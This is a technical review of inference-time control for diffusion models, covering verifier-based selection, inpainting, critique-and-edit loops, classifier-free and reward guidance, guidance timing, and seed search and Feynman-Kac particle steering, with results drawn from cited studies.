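When images are generated until a scorer accepts one, the scorer's errors limit the success rate, and more attempts can't raise it further. If 15% of generated images are correct ($p=0.15$), a scorer that accepts 90% of correct images and 10% of wrong ones brings the success rate to 61%. A scorer that accepts 95% of correct images and 50% of wrong ones brings it to only 25%.

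On GenEval, Xu and colleagues found that NVILA-Lite-2B-Verifier, a small model trained for this kind of check, accepted 81–93% of correct images and 5–15% of wrong ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, accepted 93–98% of correct images but also 40–70% of wrong ones. Even with a better threshold, selecting images with Qwen gave a final accuracy 2 to 7 points lower than selecting with NVILA.

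With NVILA and at most four attempts per request, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score rose from 67.8% to 79.9%. Requests took 2.1 images on average, because easy prompts usually passed on the first attempt. For the same number of generated images, this worked better than generating a fixed number per request and keeping the highest-scoring one.

Keeping the highest-scoring image doesn't require a threshold, but the scorer's mistakes still limit the result. In Bhatnagar's tests, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model selected a correct image from 16 candidates for 58.8% of prompts, although 75.6% of prompts had at least one correct candidate. Doubling the candidates to 32 raised the result only to 60.3%. Selecting with PickScore gave 46.5%, not far above the 41.2% for a single image.

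Selecting images with a scorer can give worse results than selecting at random. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a random choice among 12 Qwen-Image pictures was correct for 76.5% of difficult prompts, and a perfect choice for 95.6%. One small scorer, trained on altered captions, did 6.5 percentage points worse than random. Scorers should therefore be compared with random selection, using the number of images planned for actual use. The scorer proposed in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) had a lead within sampling noise when there were few candidates, and the lead became clear only at 16 images on SD-Turbo and 30 on FLUX.1-schnell.

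Selection also makes the result harder to evaluate. Bhatnagar used a second vision-language model as a judge, and it passed 34.7% of the wrong best-of-16 images but only 18.8% of the wrong images from the trained model. Each best-of-16 image had already received the highest of sixteen scores from a similar model, so its faults were likely to be ones that such models miss. The judge rated best-of-16 level with the trained model, but people rated it 5.5 points lower.

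People can also select images. When they chose from eight images, they found a correct one for 79.1% of prompts, while the automatic judges found one among the same eight for 69.8%. The comparison may favour people a little, since the person who chose an image also decided whether it was correct. Still, it supports the common practice of showing users several images.

### Redrawing part of an image

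Selection throws away a whole image even if only one hand is wrong. Masked regeneration, or inpainting, keeps the rest. The user or a detector supplies a mask $m$, which is 1 inside the faulty region and 0 elsewhere. The sampler starts a new run, and after each step to noise level $s$ it resets everything outside the mask to the original image $x_0$ with the matching amount of noise:

$$x_s \leftarrow m\odot x_s+(1-m)\odot\big((1-s)\,x_0+s\,\epsilon\big),$$

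where $\odot$ multiplies the values at each position. At every step the network receives the surroundings together with the unfinished region, which helps it match the lighting and perspective. RePaint, a widely used version, also goes back to a higher noise level several times and denoises again, so that the new region has more chances to fit.

In a model that works with compressed images, the mask applies to the compressed grid. One cell in Stable Diffusion 1.x covers 8 by 8 pixels, so the edge of the repair is coarse. The decoder can also slightly change pixels outside the mask. Pasting the original pixels back there undoes those changes but may leave a visible seam. An API user needs the provider to offer an editing function. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT Images 2.6 is here*, OpenAI's API now lets developers mark the area they want to change.

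Repair can save many attempts when a prompt has several parts. Suppose an image needs three objects, and each comes out right half the time, independently of the others. Only one image in eight has all three right, so starting over until one does takes eight runs on average. Repair redraws only the wrong objects. The first image has 1.5 of these on average, and each takes an average of two redraws, so repair averages four runs, including the first. This assumes someone can locate each fault and a redraw doesn't damage anything else.

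Locating the fault automatically is difficult. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Visual Artifacts in Diffusion Models via Explainable AI-based Flaw Activation Maps*, trained a classifier to tell real images from generated ones and mapped the regions that most influenced it to classify an image as generated. They used these maps to train diffusion models, so their results don't show whether the maps are accurate enough to repair individual images. The maps may also mark regions that look fine to a person.

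The size of the mask also affects how closely a repair matches the original pixels. Lee and colleagues measured this for RePaint on images of faces, using peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is closer. RePaint scored 49.6 when the mask consisted of alternating lines, 30.1 with narrow masks and 23.4 with wide ones. The model has to invent much more behind a wide mask, though a repair doesn't need to reproduce what was there before.

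### Loops of criticism and editing

A vision-language model can find the fault in an image and describe the correction in words. In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026), a generator makes a first image, a vision-language model compares it with the prompt and requests a change, and an editing model makes that change. The loop repeats with the edited image. The paper reports better results than generating images in parallel and selecting one, with Nano-Banana and Qwen-Image among the models tested. Bhatnagar cites an advantage for this kind of refinement on spatial prompts, where generating more images helped least in his tests.

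Editing can succeed where selection can't because it starts from an image that is already partly right. If a generator always puts the laptop on the wrong side of the pizza, an editing model may still swap them. The formula $1-(1-p)^n$ no longer limits the chance of success, since the final image doesn't come from the original generator and prompt alone.

Measuring how much a loop adds requires comparing it with selection on the same budget. Xu and colleagues did this for GEMS, a related system that plans an image, checks each attempt and rewrites the prompt, with up to five attempts. GEMS reports raising Z-Image-Turbo's GenEval score from 77% to 86%. Retrying with the original prompt gained 5.7 points with a general verifier and 8.1 with NVILA, so selection accounts for most of the 9-point improvement.

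The result is different on GenEval 2, which has longer prompts with three to ten requirements. GEMS reports a rise from 31.0 to 63.5. Choosing the best of five images with the benchmark's own evaluator gives 48.7, the highest score any selection from those five could reach. Allowing for sampling error, Xu and colleagues attribute at least about 12 points to planning and prompt rewriting. But they couldn't rerun GEMS, so differences in seeds or settings may explain part of the gap.

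ReflectionFlow and Reflect-DiT revise their own images. On GenEval, ReflectionFlow scores 91%, compared with 85% for a search over 32 samples, and Reflect-DiT scores 81%, compared with 75% for picking the best of 20 samples. Both methods train the generator to make revisions, so they are partly interventions on the weights.

The vision-language model's ability to detect faults also limits these loops. A critic with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's error rates would accept 40–70% of wrong images and end the loop there. If it wrongly reports a fault, the editor changes a correct image.

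### Control, auditing, persistence and cost

The operator controls a filter by setting its threshold, and controls selection by choosing the scorer and the number of images. They can change any of these settings for a single request. This control is coarse because a filter or selector accepts or rejects whole images. Repair is more precise if the mask or edit instruction is correct.

The decisions are easy to audit. An operator can store each image with its score and threshold, and a person can check the decision by looking at the image. But this doesn't explain why the model produced a bad image.

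An output method often still works when the model changes, since it only needs images. NVILA separated correct from wrong GenEval images almost equally well for all four generators that Xu and colleagues tested. It transferred less well to new kinds of prompt. On GenEval 2, it rarely accepted an image, and retrying added only 4.2 points. Anyone who has a model's open weights can also run it without the filter, so a filter only protects systems that its operator controls.

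Scoring an image can take far less time than generating it. In Bhatnagar's tests on an A100 processor, an image took 1.75 seconds to generate and 0.04 seconds to score, so best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds. Scoring images partway through generation and stopping the weak ones saves some of that time. Whether training the model would take less compute overall depends on how many requests it will serve.

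Selection does little damage to images in general. Xu and colleagues found that three preference scores stayed level or rose slightly, while variety fell by 1–5%. But selection can replace a correct image with a wrong one, since NVILA rejected 7–19% of correct images. If the model never produces a correct image for a prompt, an accurate filter rejects every attempt, and best-of-n returns a wrong image. Getting a correct one then requires a different prompt, an edit by another model, or a change to the generator.

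## Guiding each denoising step and finding when it works

If a model almost never puts the laptop to the left of the pizza, generating more images wastes most of the computation. Guidance steers every image towards the goal by shifting the network's prediction at each denoising step. Whether this helps or spoils the image depends on how strong the shift is and at which steps it is applied.

### Classifier guidance from Bayes' rule

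Suppose a network generates animals of all kinds and someone wants cats. Bayes' rule relates the noisy states that lead to cats to noisy states in general:

$$p(x_t\mid y)=\frac{p(x_t)\,p(y\mid x_t)}{p(y)},$$

where $y$ stands for "cat". Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to $x_t$. Since $p(y)$ doesn't depend on $x_t$, it drops out:

$$\nabla\log p(x_t\mid y)=\nabla\log p(x_t)+\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

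The network already supplies the first term on the right, which equals $-\hat\epsilon/t$ for the straight-line mixture of image and noise. The other term is the gradient of a classifier that takes a noisy state and estimates the probability that the finished image will show a cat. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021), Dhariwal and Nichol trained such a classifier on noisy images and used its gradients to steer a diffusion model.

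Converting this sum into clean estimates, and adding a weight $w$, gives

$$\hat x_0^{\text{guided}}=\hat x_0+w\,\frac{t^2}{1-t}\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x_t).$$

At noise level 0.5, the factor $t^2/(1-t)$ is 0.5. If the classifier's log-probability rises by 0.4 per unit of some image value, guidance raises the clean estimate of that value by 0.2 at $w=1$ and by 1.0 at $w=5$. A step from noise level $t$ to $s$ moves the state by only a fraction $1-s/t$ of this shift, so going from 0.5 to 0.45 applies a tenth of it. Later steps apply guidance again.

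Following a classifier's gradient can raise the classifier's score without producing a better image of a cat. Ho and Salimans, in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), compared this to an adversarial attack, which changes an image to confuse a classifier. Their alternative needs no classifier, because the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt contains the gradient. Peng and Ma, in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* (2026), prove that the difference contains the gradient for the straight-line mixture, assuming an ideal network.

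### Guidance by the gradient of a reward

The same derivation works for any reward that one can differentiate. Replace the classifier's log-probability with $\lambda r(\hat x_0)$, the reward of the current clean estimate times a strength. At each step, the code runs the network backwards to get the reward's gradient with respect to the noisy state, then shifts the clean estimate by

$$\lambda\,\frac{t^2}{1-t}\,\nabla_{x_t}\,r\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big).$$

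By the chain rule, this gradient is the slope $g$ of the reward multiplied by the response of the clean estimate to a change in the state. Peng and Ma show that, for an ideal network, this response is $(1-t)/t^2$ times $C$, the covariance matrix of the clean images that could still result from the current state. The factors involving $t$ cancel, so the shift is $\lambda C g$.

Reward guidance therefore acts on whatever is still undecided. Suppose the reward has a slope of 2 for some value and $\lambda=1$. When that value has a variance of 0.25 across the images still possible, the shift is 0.5. Once the variance has fallen to 0.01, the shift is 0.02. If every image the run could still produce has a red bicycle, a reward for blue bicycles has no effect. Code that saves computation by adding $g$ directly to the clean estimate skips this scaling by the variance, so it can change a picture in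 ways that real images never vary.

Acting early has its own problem, because a reward network trained on sharp pictures may give the blurry clean estimate a meaningless score.

### Why too much guidance spoils images

In terms of clean estimates, classifier-free guidance computes

$$\hat x_0^{\text{guided}}=\hat x_0^{\text{cond}}+(w-1)\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\hat x_0^{\text{cond}}-\hat x_0^{\text{uncond}}.$$

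The target lies beyond the network's prediction for the prompt when $w>1$. Peng and Ma illustrate this with clusters of data arranged in a circle of radius 1. At pure noise, the prediction without a prompt is the centre of the circle, and the prediction with a prompt is the requested cluster. At $w=3$ the sampler therefore moves towards a point at radius 3, where there are no data. The classifier gradient doesn't correct this, because the probability of the requested cluster keeps rising further out, even though the density of data there falls towards zero. Similarly, an image can become easier to classify as a cat rather than a dog while looking less like a photograph.

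The network must then denoise a state unlike those it was trained on, so its next prediction is less reliable, and the deviations can accumulate. *Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (2026) attributes the harsh, "deep-fried" look of strongly guided Stable Diffusion 3.5 images to this accumulation.

Guidance also reduces variety, for a related reason. Peng and Ma show that it makes neighbouring trajectories converge when images that fit a prompt differ from one another less than images in general do, which is usually the case. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, demonstrated the loss on one-dimensional data where the requested class had two clusters. At $w=6$, one of the clusters received almost no samples. They used exact predictions instead of a network's, so the guidance formula itself caused the loss.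 In Stable Diffusion XL, they saw high weights pull the images for a prompt towards a few similar compositions.

Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, attribute oversaturated colours to the part of $\Delta$ that is parallel to the conditional clean estimate. Adding this part multiplies the estimate by a constant, much like turning up the contrast. If the parallel part is a tenth as long as the estimate, the multiplier is 1.4 at $w=5$ and 2.4 at $w=15$. Guiding with the parallel part alone raised saturation and barely changed quality. Using only the remaining part, which is orthogonal to the estimate, improved quality without oversaturating the image.

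This experiment shows that the parallel part causes saturation, but there may be other causes. Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, blame redundant information that builds up in the image's low frequencies, meaning its broad areas of colour and brightness. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) argues that removing the parallel part slows the estimate's growth but doesn't stop it. By Pythagoras' theorem, an orthogonal part 30% as long as the estimate still makes the estimate 56% longer at $w=5$.

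### Two corrections

Sadat and colleagues used their finding to design adaptive projected guidance (APG), which shrinks the parallel part of $\Delta$, caps the length of the update, and subtracts some of the previous steps' updates. It has to be applied to clean estimates, since they found that projecting the raw output did little. APG adds almost no computation. The table compares it with ordinary guidance at the same weight. EDM2-S and DiT-XL/2 generate images from class labels, and recall measures variety.

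| Model and weight | FID, lower is better | Recall, higher is better | Colour saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S, $w=4$ | 10.42 → 6.49 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 0.46 → 0.33 |
| DiT-XL/2, $w=4$ | 19.14 → 9.34 | 0.35 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.30 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, $w=10$ | 27.53 → 22.21 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.36 → 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, $w=15$ | 26.29 → 25.35 | 0.49 → 0.50 | 0.28 → 0.18 |

On Stable Diffusion XL, APG corrected the colours but barely increased variety. The guidance weights in the APG tests were also very high. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured an FID of 2.23 for EDM2-S with ordinary guidance at $w=1.4$. The two evaluations may differ, but the gap in FID suggests that lowering the weight works better than APG when the prompt doesn't require a high weight.

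*Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) supports the projection, again with a modest gain. It uses autoguidance, which pushes away from a weaker model's predictions instead of predictions made without a prompt. The parallel part made up 50–60% of the update's length, and removing it raised the usable guidance weight from about 2 to between 2.5 and 3.

Peng and Ma propose limiting the overshoot directly. Their method, PMC-CFG, keeps the direction of ordinary guidance and uses the largest weight, up to the one requested, for which

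$$\|\hat x_0^{\text{guided}}\|\le\Gamma\,\|\hat x_0^{\text{cond}}\|.$$

The user chooses $\Gamma$. In the circle example, with a requested weight of 3 and $\Gamma=1.2$, the first step uses a weight of 1.2, so the target lies at radius 1.2 instead of 3. The two predictions are closer together later in the run. Once $\Delta$ is 0.05 long, the full weight of 3 gives a length of 1.1, which is below $\Gamma$, so the method does not reduce the weight. The method finds the weight by solving a quadratic equation at each step, which requires no extra pass through the network. Peng and Ma report a better balance between following the condition and keeping variety on ImageNet and Stable Diffusion 3.5, particularly at high requested weights.

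### Negative prompts

A negative prompt names something the image should not contain. The sampler uses it in place of the empty prompt:

$$v=v_{\text{neg}}+w\,(v_{\text{pos}}-v_{\text{neg}}).$$

At $w=5$ this is five times the prediction for the wanted prompt minus four times the prediction for the unwanted one. By Bayes' rule, it moves the state in a direction that makes the wanted description more probable relative to the unwanted one. It takes no more compute than ordinary guidance because it uses the same number of predictions. But at $w=1$ the negative term drops out, so a model that runs without guidance, such as Lens-Turbo, can't use negative prompts in this form.

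The concept also has to start appearing before the negative prompt can act on it properly. *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) traced attention maps for a picture of a woman, with "glasses" as the negative prompt. The word "glasses" didn't attend to the right place until the eighth step. The network processes the two prompts separately, and the sampler then subtracts the results, so the negative prompt has no face to attend to until the positive prompt has produced one.

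Negative prompts don't reliably keep a concept out of an image. In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) needed to start their experiments from images without a given concept. Negative guidance alone didn't reliably produce them, so they also checked the images and discarded seeds that still produced the concept.

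### Guiding only some of the steps

Ordinary guidance uses the same weight at every step. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found guidance harmful in the early, high-noise steps, useful in the middle steps and largely unnecessary near the end. They therefore applied the chosen weight only within a middle interval of noise levels and used the ordinary prediction with the prompt ($w=1$) elsewhere.

| Model, on ImageNet at 512 pixels | FID with guidance throughout | FID with guidance in an interval | Weight |
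|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.68 | 1.4 → 2.1 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.40 | 1.2 → 2.0 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.40 | 1.5 → 2.5 |

The best interval for EDM2-XXL covered 6 of 32 steps, from a noise level of about 0.62 down to 0.16 on the straight-line scale. With Stable Diffusion XL, the researchers guided half of the steps, from about 0.84 to 0.22, with a guidance weight of 16. Images kept more natural colours and more varied compositions, and sampling was over 20% faster because unguided steps need only one prediction. The researchers chose the Stable Diffusion XL settings by inspecting images, so the evidence for text-to-image models is weaker than the FID results.

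*Saddle-Free Guidance* (2025) tested guidance intervals on newer models. An interval made images from FLUX.1-dev more diverse but less faithful to the prompt, and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium more diverse but somewhat lower in quality.

To find a good interval for guidance, one can guide from the first step, delay the start until results stop improving, and then separately look for the earliest step at which guidance can stop. Where guidance starts matters much more than where it stops. Testing one step at a time is misleading, because Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the harm from guidance builds up over consecutive steps. The best interval for EDM2-S stayed the same when they halved or doubled the number of steps.

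### What the model settles when

The useful steps at which to intervene depend on what one wants to change. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied this in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, using sparse autoencoders to strengthen features for particular objects and styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They divided a run of 50 steps into an early stage (the first 40%), a middle stage (the next 40%) and a final stage (the last 20%).

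In each stage of denoising, the researchers tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture, and to give pictures a cartoon, beach or painted look. In the early stage, the objects moved to the chosen quarter, but the style features rearranged the scene without producing the style. In the middle stage, the style features produced the style without changing the layout. Trying to move an object caused distortions, and in one picture a teacup turned into a book while the original large book remained in place. In the final stage, neither kind of edit changed more than fine texture.

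The layout begins to form even earlier than the edits suggest. Tinaz and colleagues used activations from the first step to predict where the objects named in the prompt would end up. The predicted and actual regions had an average overlap of about 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. The clean estimate at that point showed nothing recognisable, so a person watching previews of the run would notice the layout well after it had started to form.

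Sammani and colleagues used a simpler intervention than these activation edits: changing the prompt during a run, which works with any model whose host can do so. They started with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step, and let the run finish. A vision-language model then judged whether the person was old. They repeated this with 100 seeds at every step to get a concept insertion curve, which shows the share of images that contain the concept for each switching step.

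They did this for about 800 combinations of concept and setting, on Stable Diffusion 2.1, XL and 3.5, PixArt-alpha and FLUX.1-dev. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added early in the run. Age and gender could usually be added as late as the middle, and accessories even later. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, adding an accessory still worked half the time after 47% of the run, compared with 31% for physical traits. In Stable Diffusion XL, the figure for accessories was 59%.

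The setting also matters, and concepts that fit the scene could generally be added later in denoising. In Stable Diffusion XL, a baby had to be added earlier to a bus stop than to a playground, and surgical scrubs had to be added earlier to a street than to a hospital. Rewording the prompts shifted the curves slightly but kept the same pattern, and four vision-language models gave similar results for animals.

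Concepts usually settled earlier in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 than in the other models. Part of that difference may come from the schedules, because Sammani and colleagues compared models by position in the schedule, and the same position can mean different amounts of noise in different models.

Tinaz and colleagues could change style in the middle of a run but not at the start, while Sammani and colleagues found that style must enter early. These findings are compatible if a style needs most of the middle steps. Sammani and colleagues switched the prompt, and a switched prompt stays in force until the end of the run, so a switch at the first step also acts throughout the middle. Their curve therefore shows the latest point at which a switch is still useful, whereas Tinaz and colleagues confined each edit to one stage and tested that stage alone. Tinaz and colleagues also matched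 features across stages by the similarity of their labels, so style features from the middle may have no good equivalent at the start.

### Why some decisions are so sudden

A small calculation shows why broad properties settle early and abruptly. Suppose images come in two equally common groups, and $n$ image values are all $+1$ in one group and all $-1$ in the other. In a noisy state, the average of these values has a signal of $1-t$ and noise of $t/\sqrt n$, so the ratio of signal to noise is

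$$\frac{\sqrt n\,(1-t)}{t}.$$

The best guess about the group is right 69% of the time when the ratio is 0.5 and 98% of the time when it is 2. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 2 as the noise level falls from 0.95 to 0.83 for a difference spread over 100 values, and from 0.67 to 0.33 for a difference in a single value. Night and day differ across the whole picture, while a pair of glasses changes only a small part, so the time of day should settle earlier and within a narrower window. Sammani and colleagues observed this pattern, though real images don't fall neatly into two groups.

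Physicists analyse the change as a transition in which one broad set of possible outcomes splits into separate ones. Biroli and colleagues use a dataset to predict when generated images specialise to a class, which they call "speciation". Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cite this work and suggest checking whether that period coincides with the interval where guidance helps.

### Steering strength in text diffusion

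Different properties also settle at different times in diffusion language models. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) tracked topic, sentiment and style features in four of these models. In MDLM, which has 124 million parameters, topic features had completed half of their growth by step 22 of 1,024, and sentiment features by step 232. In Dream, which has 7 billion, all three properties settled in the last quarter of the run. An interval tuned on one model can therefore entirely miss the useful steps of another.

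Their adaptive method edits the activations more strongly when the relevant features are growing fastest. The reasoning is as follows. Let $\alpha_t$ be the strength of the edit at a step, $s_t$ the effect per unit of strength, and $\tfrac12 c_t\alpha_t^2$ the damage to the text. Minimising the total damage for a fixed total effect gives

$$\alpha_t\propto \frac{s_t}{c_t}.$$

In MDLM, 71% of the growth in topic features happens in the first eighth of the run. This schedule would produce the same change as a constant one with about a quarter of the damage, assuming that the remaining growth is spread evenly, that damage counts equally at every step, and that growth accurately reflects the effect of an edit.

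On that model, constant and adaptive steering both reached a classifier confidence of about 89%, averaged over the three properties. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from 46.0 without steering to 86.3 with constant steering and 59.7 with adaptive steering.

Across all four models, adaptive steering gave better text in 82.2% of comparisons at equal confidence, and it beat steering within a fixed interval in 71.5%. But at equal text quality, it achieved higher confidence than constant steering in only 46.7% of comparisons, so it mainly prevents damage rather than making steering more powerful. When steering several properties at once on Dream, it produced less fluent text than constant steering (1.34 against 1.69 on a five-point scale).

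The best strength may also differ between runs. *TRACESTEER* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the strength from the current step and the uncertainty of the model's previous predictions, and computes a new steering direction at every step. On LLaDA-8B-Instruct, it raised the share of answers to open questions that were both true and informative from 40.3% to 51.3%, while a fixed vector reached 42.2%. Because the direction and the strength both change, this comparison doesn't show how much timing contributed.

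### Measuring the right step for a given change

An insertion curve takes little time to make:

1. Write a neutral prompt and a version that adds the concept. Discard seeds for which the neutral prompt already produces the concept.
2. Run the neutral prompt and save the state at perhaps eight evenly spaced steps, including the start.
3. Continue from each saved state with the new prompt. If the sampler adds noise, reuse the same random draws.
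4. Have a person or a vision-language model check each finished image for the concept, and plot the share of successes against the switching step.
5. Switch before the curve falls. To preserve as much of the original picture as possible, choose a step where success is between 50% and 70%.

With 40 steps, eight switching points and one neutral run take 220 steps per seed, the equivalent of 5.5 complete runs. At the speed of Lens, 100 seeds would take about half an hour and give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points around a success rate of 50%.

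The range of 50–70% comes from Sammani and colleagues, who used such curves to edit images for 88 pairs of prompts, with 20 seeds per pair. They used CLIP vectors to compare the edited image with the original, and the change in the image with the change in the prompt.

| Switching point | Similarity to the original image | Agreement with the requested change |
|---|---|---|
| Late, 30% success | 0.934 | 0.101 |
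| 50% success | 0.889 | 0.139 |
| 70% success | 0.835 | 0.168 |
| Early, 90% success | 0.768 | 0.196 |

Switching late preserves the original image mainly because the edit often has no effect. Switching early makes the requested change more reliably, but it may also replace the background or give the person a different face. With the switch at 50%, the method beat an established attention-map editor, which scored 0.867 for similarity and 0.098 for agreement.

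When Sammani and colleagues tried to remove a concept by starting with a prompt that included it and switching to the neutral one, the switch stopped working considerably earlier in the run than it had for insertion. It is therefore better to leave an unwanted object out of the prompt from the start.

A curve applies only to the model, setting and type of intervention that produced it. A reward gradient or an activation edit needs its own test, in which that intervention, rather than the new prompt, is introduced at different steps. If the success rate is low even when the new prompt is used from the first step, the model can't reliably follow that prompt, and better timing won't help.

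## Searching among noise seeds and partial runs

Guidance changes the course of each run. An alternative is to leave the network's predictions alone and search for a run that scores well. The search may try many seeds, or score unfinished runs, stop the weak ones and copy the strong ones. It needs only a number for each image, so it also works with scorers that have no useful gradient, such as a program that counts objects.

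### Choosing the starting noise

With a deterministic sampler, the prompt and the starting noise determine the image, so a model can fail a prompt with one seed and get it right with another. Guimarães and Perona (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Progressive Seed Pruning*, found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 got 43.4% of GenEval prompts right with one random seed and 54.2% when ImageReward picked the best of four.

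Trying unrelated seeds and keeping the best image is random search, which is the same as best-of-n. Local search makes use of what it has already found. It takes the best seed so far, $z$, and creates neighbours

$$z'=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z+\rho\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is fresh noise. The square root keeps the variance the same, so each neighbour is still ordinary noise. At $\rho=0.3$ its correlation with $z$ is about 0.95. The search runs several neighbours, moves to the best one and repeats. This works only if good seeds tend to lie close together, and the search can get stuck around a mediocre seed.

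Noise optimisation calculates which way to move. If $F(z)$ is the image that a complete run produces from $z$, each update is

$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z\, r(F(z)),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, which takes a lot of time and memory. The updates can also produce noise that no sampler would draw. For the 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion 1.x image, the length of a random noise vector is nearly always between 126 and 130. Repeated updates can push the length well outside that range, where the network has had no training. Su, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoff in Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, describe searches for better starting noise as unstable and much more expensive than best-of-n.

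### Feynman-Kac steering

Best-of-n completes every run, even one that is clearly failing halfway. Feynman-Kac steering, which Singhal and colleagues developed, moves computation to more promising runs:

1. Start $k$ runs, called particles, from different seeds.
2. Denoise all of them to a checkpoint.
3. Score each particle's clean estimate with the reward.
4. Convert the scores into weights with a function called a potential.
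5. Draw $k$ particles from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights. This copies some and drops others.
6. Continue to the next checkpoint with a sampler that adds fresh noise, so that copies develop differently.

The last checkpoint scores the finished images. In the main text-to-image tests, the method then returned the one with the highest reward.

The potentials $G_1,\dots,G_m$ at the $m$ checkpoints have to satisfy

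$$G_1\,G_2\cdots G_m=\exp(\lambda\, r(x_0)).$$

Each resampling multiplies a path's relative probability by its potential. If the potentials along a path multiply to $\exp(\lambda r)$, their combined effect is the reweighting that defines the tilted distribution, so with enough particles the finished images follow that distribution. Inaccurate intermediate scores only increase the number of particles needed.

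The simplest choice is the difference potential, $G_j=\exp(\lambda(r_j-r_{j-1}))$ with $r_0=0$. Multiplying the potentials cancels every intermediate score and leaves only the final one.

Suppose four runs reach the first checkpoint with rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, and $\lambda=2$.

| Run | Reward | $\exp(2r)$ | Probability per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.49 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
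| B | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| D | 1.4 | 16.44 | 0.62 | 2.46 |

Four draws might give three copies of D and one of C. D has a 2% chance of not being drawn at all and a 14% chance of being drawn all four times. Suppose that at the next checkpoint a copy of D scores 1.5 and C scores 1.4. Their new potentials are $e^{0.2}=1.22$ and $e^{1.0}=2.72$. C gets the larger weight because it improved more, while D's early score was already counted at the first checkpoint. Multiplying the potentials from both checkpoints gives total weights of $e^{3.0}$ for D and $e^{2.8}$ for C, which match their current rewards.

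Singhal and colleagues also tested a max potential, which uses the best score a particle has reached so far and corrects for the excess at the end. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the four particles averaged 61.6% on GenEval with the max potential and 57.8% with the difference potential. But the max potential favours high-scoring particles again at every checkpoint, so the particles end up more alike.

### Comparison with preference-tuned models

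Singhal and colleagues compared steering against a version of Stable Diffusion XL trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on people's choices between pairs of images. They steered with ImageReward, using $\lambda=10$ and the max potential, and resampled every 20 steps out of 100. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has about 0.8 billion parameters by their count, and Stable Diffusion XL has 2.6 billion. The times for the DPO version are those of the original Stable Diffusion XL, which has the same architecture.

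| Model and method | GenEval | ImageReward | Seconds on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, one run | 51.0% | 0.37 | 4.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, best-of-4 | 61.7% | 0.89 | 15.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, steering with 4 particles | 62.9% | 1.01 | 17.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, one run | 55.7% | 0.87 | 11.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL with DPO, one run | 58.1% | 0.86 | 11.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL, best-of-4 | 63.5% | 1.24 | 42.3 |
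| Stable Diffusion XL, steering with 4 particles | 64.9% | 1.30 | 43.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL with DPO, steering with 4 particles | 67.6% | 1.20 | 43.5 |

With only three particles, the smaller model scored 59.9% and beat the larger, tuned one. Most of this advantage comes from choosing among several images, since best-of-4 on the smaller model also beat the tuned one. Copying and dropping runs added 1.2 points. Steering also worked on the tuned model, so steering and tuning can be combined.

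Whether the smaller model is faster than Stable Diffusion XL depends on the hardware. With four particles, the smaller model took 9.1 seconds on two processors and 17.4 seconds on one. A single run of Stable Diffusion XL took 11.5 seconds on one processor.

In later comparisons, steering showed no clear advantage over best-of-n on GenEval. Su and colleagues measured average scores across four models of 60.1% for steering with the max potential and 60.0% for best-of-8, with each method using eight runs. Guimarães and Perona found that steering scored 0.2 to 1.1 points lower than best-of-4 on three models.

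Resampling helps much more when the wanted property is rare. Singhal and colleagues steered MDLM, a text diffusion model, towards toxic text, as a way to find harmful outputs before release. A classifier labelled 0.3% of the model's ordinary outputs as toxic. Best-of-8 raised this to 3.7%, and steering with eight particles, resampled 50 times, to 53.4%. A second classifier, not used in the steering, labelled 10.8% of the best-of-8 outputs and 48.3% of the steered outputs as toxic. Best-of-n needs at least one complete run to turn out toxic by chance, whereas steering can copy a slightly toxic draft partway through and select among its continuations at the next checkpoint.

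### Unreliable early scores

A score is most useful early in a run, when much of the image can still change, but that is also when the clean estimate is too blurry for reward models to score accurately. Su and colleagues ran 16 seeds for each of 100 prompts and found that rankings based on early scores were only weakly related to the final rankings. They also tried resampling once, at different steps. Resampling early did nothing or made the images worse, resampling in the middle helped most, and resampling late had little effect because the image was already fixed.

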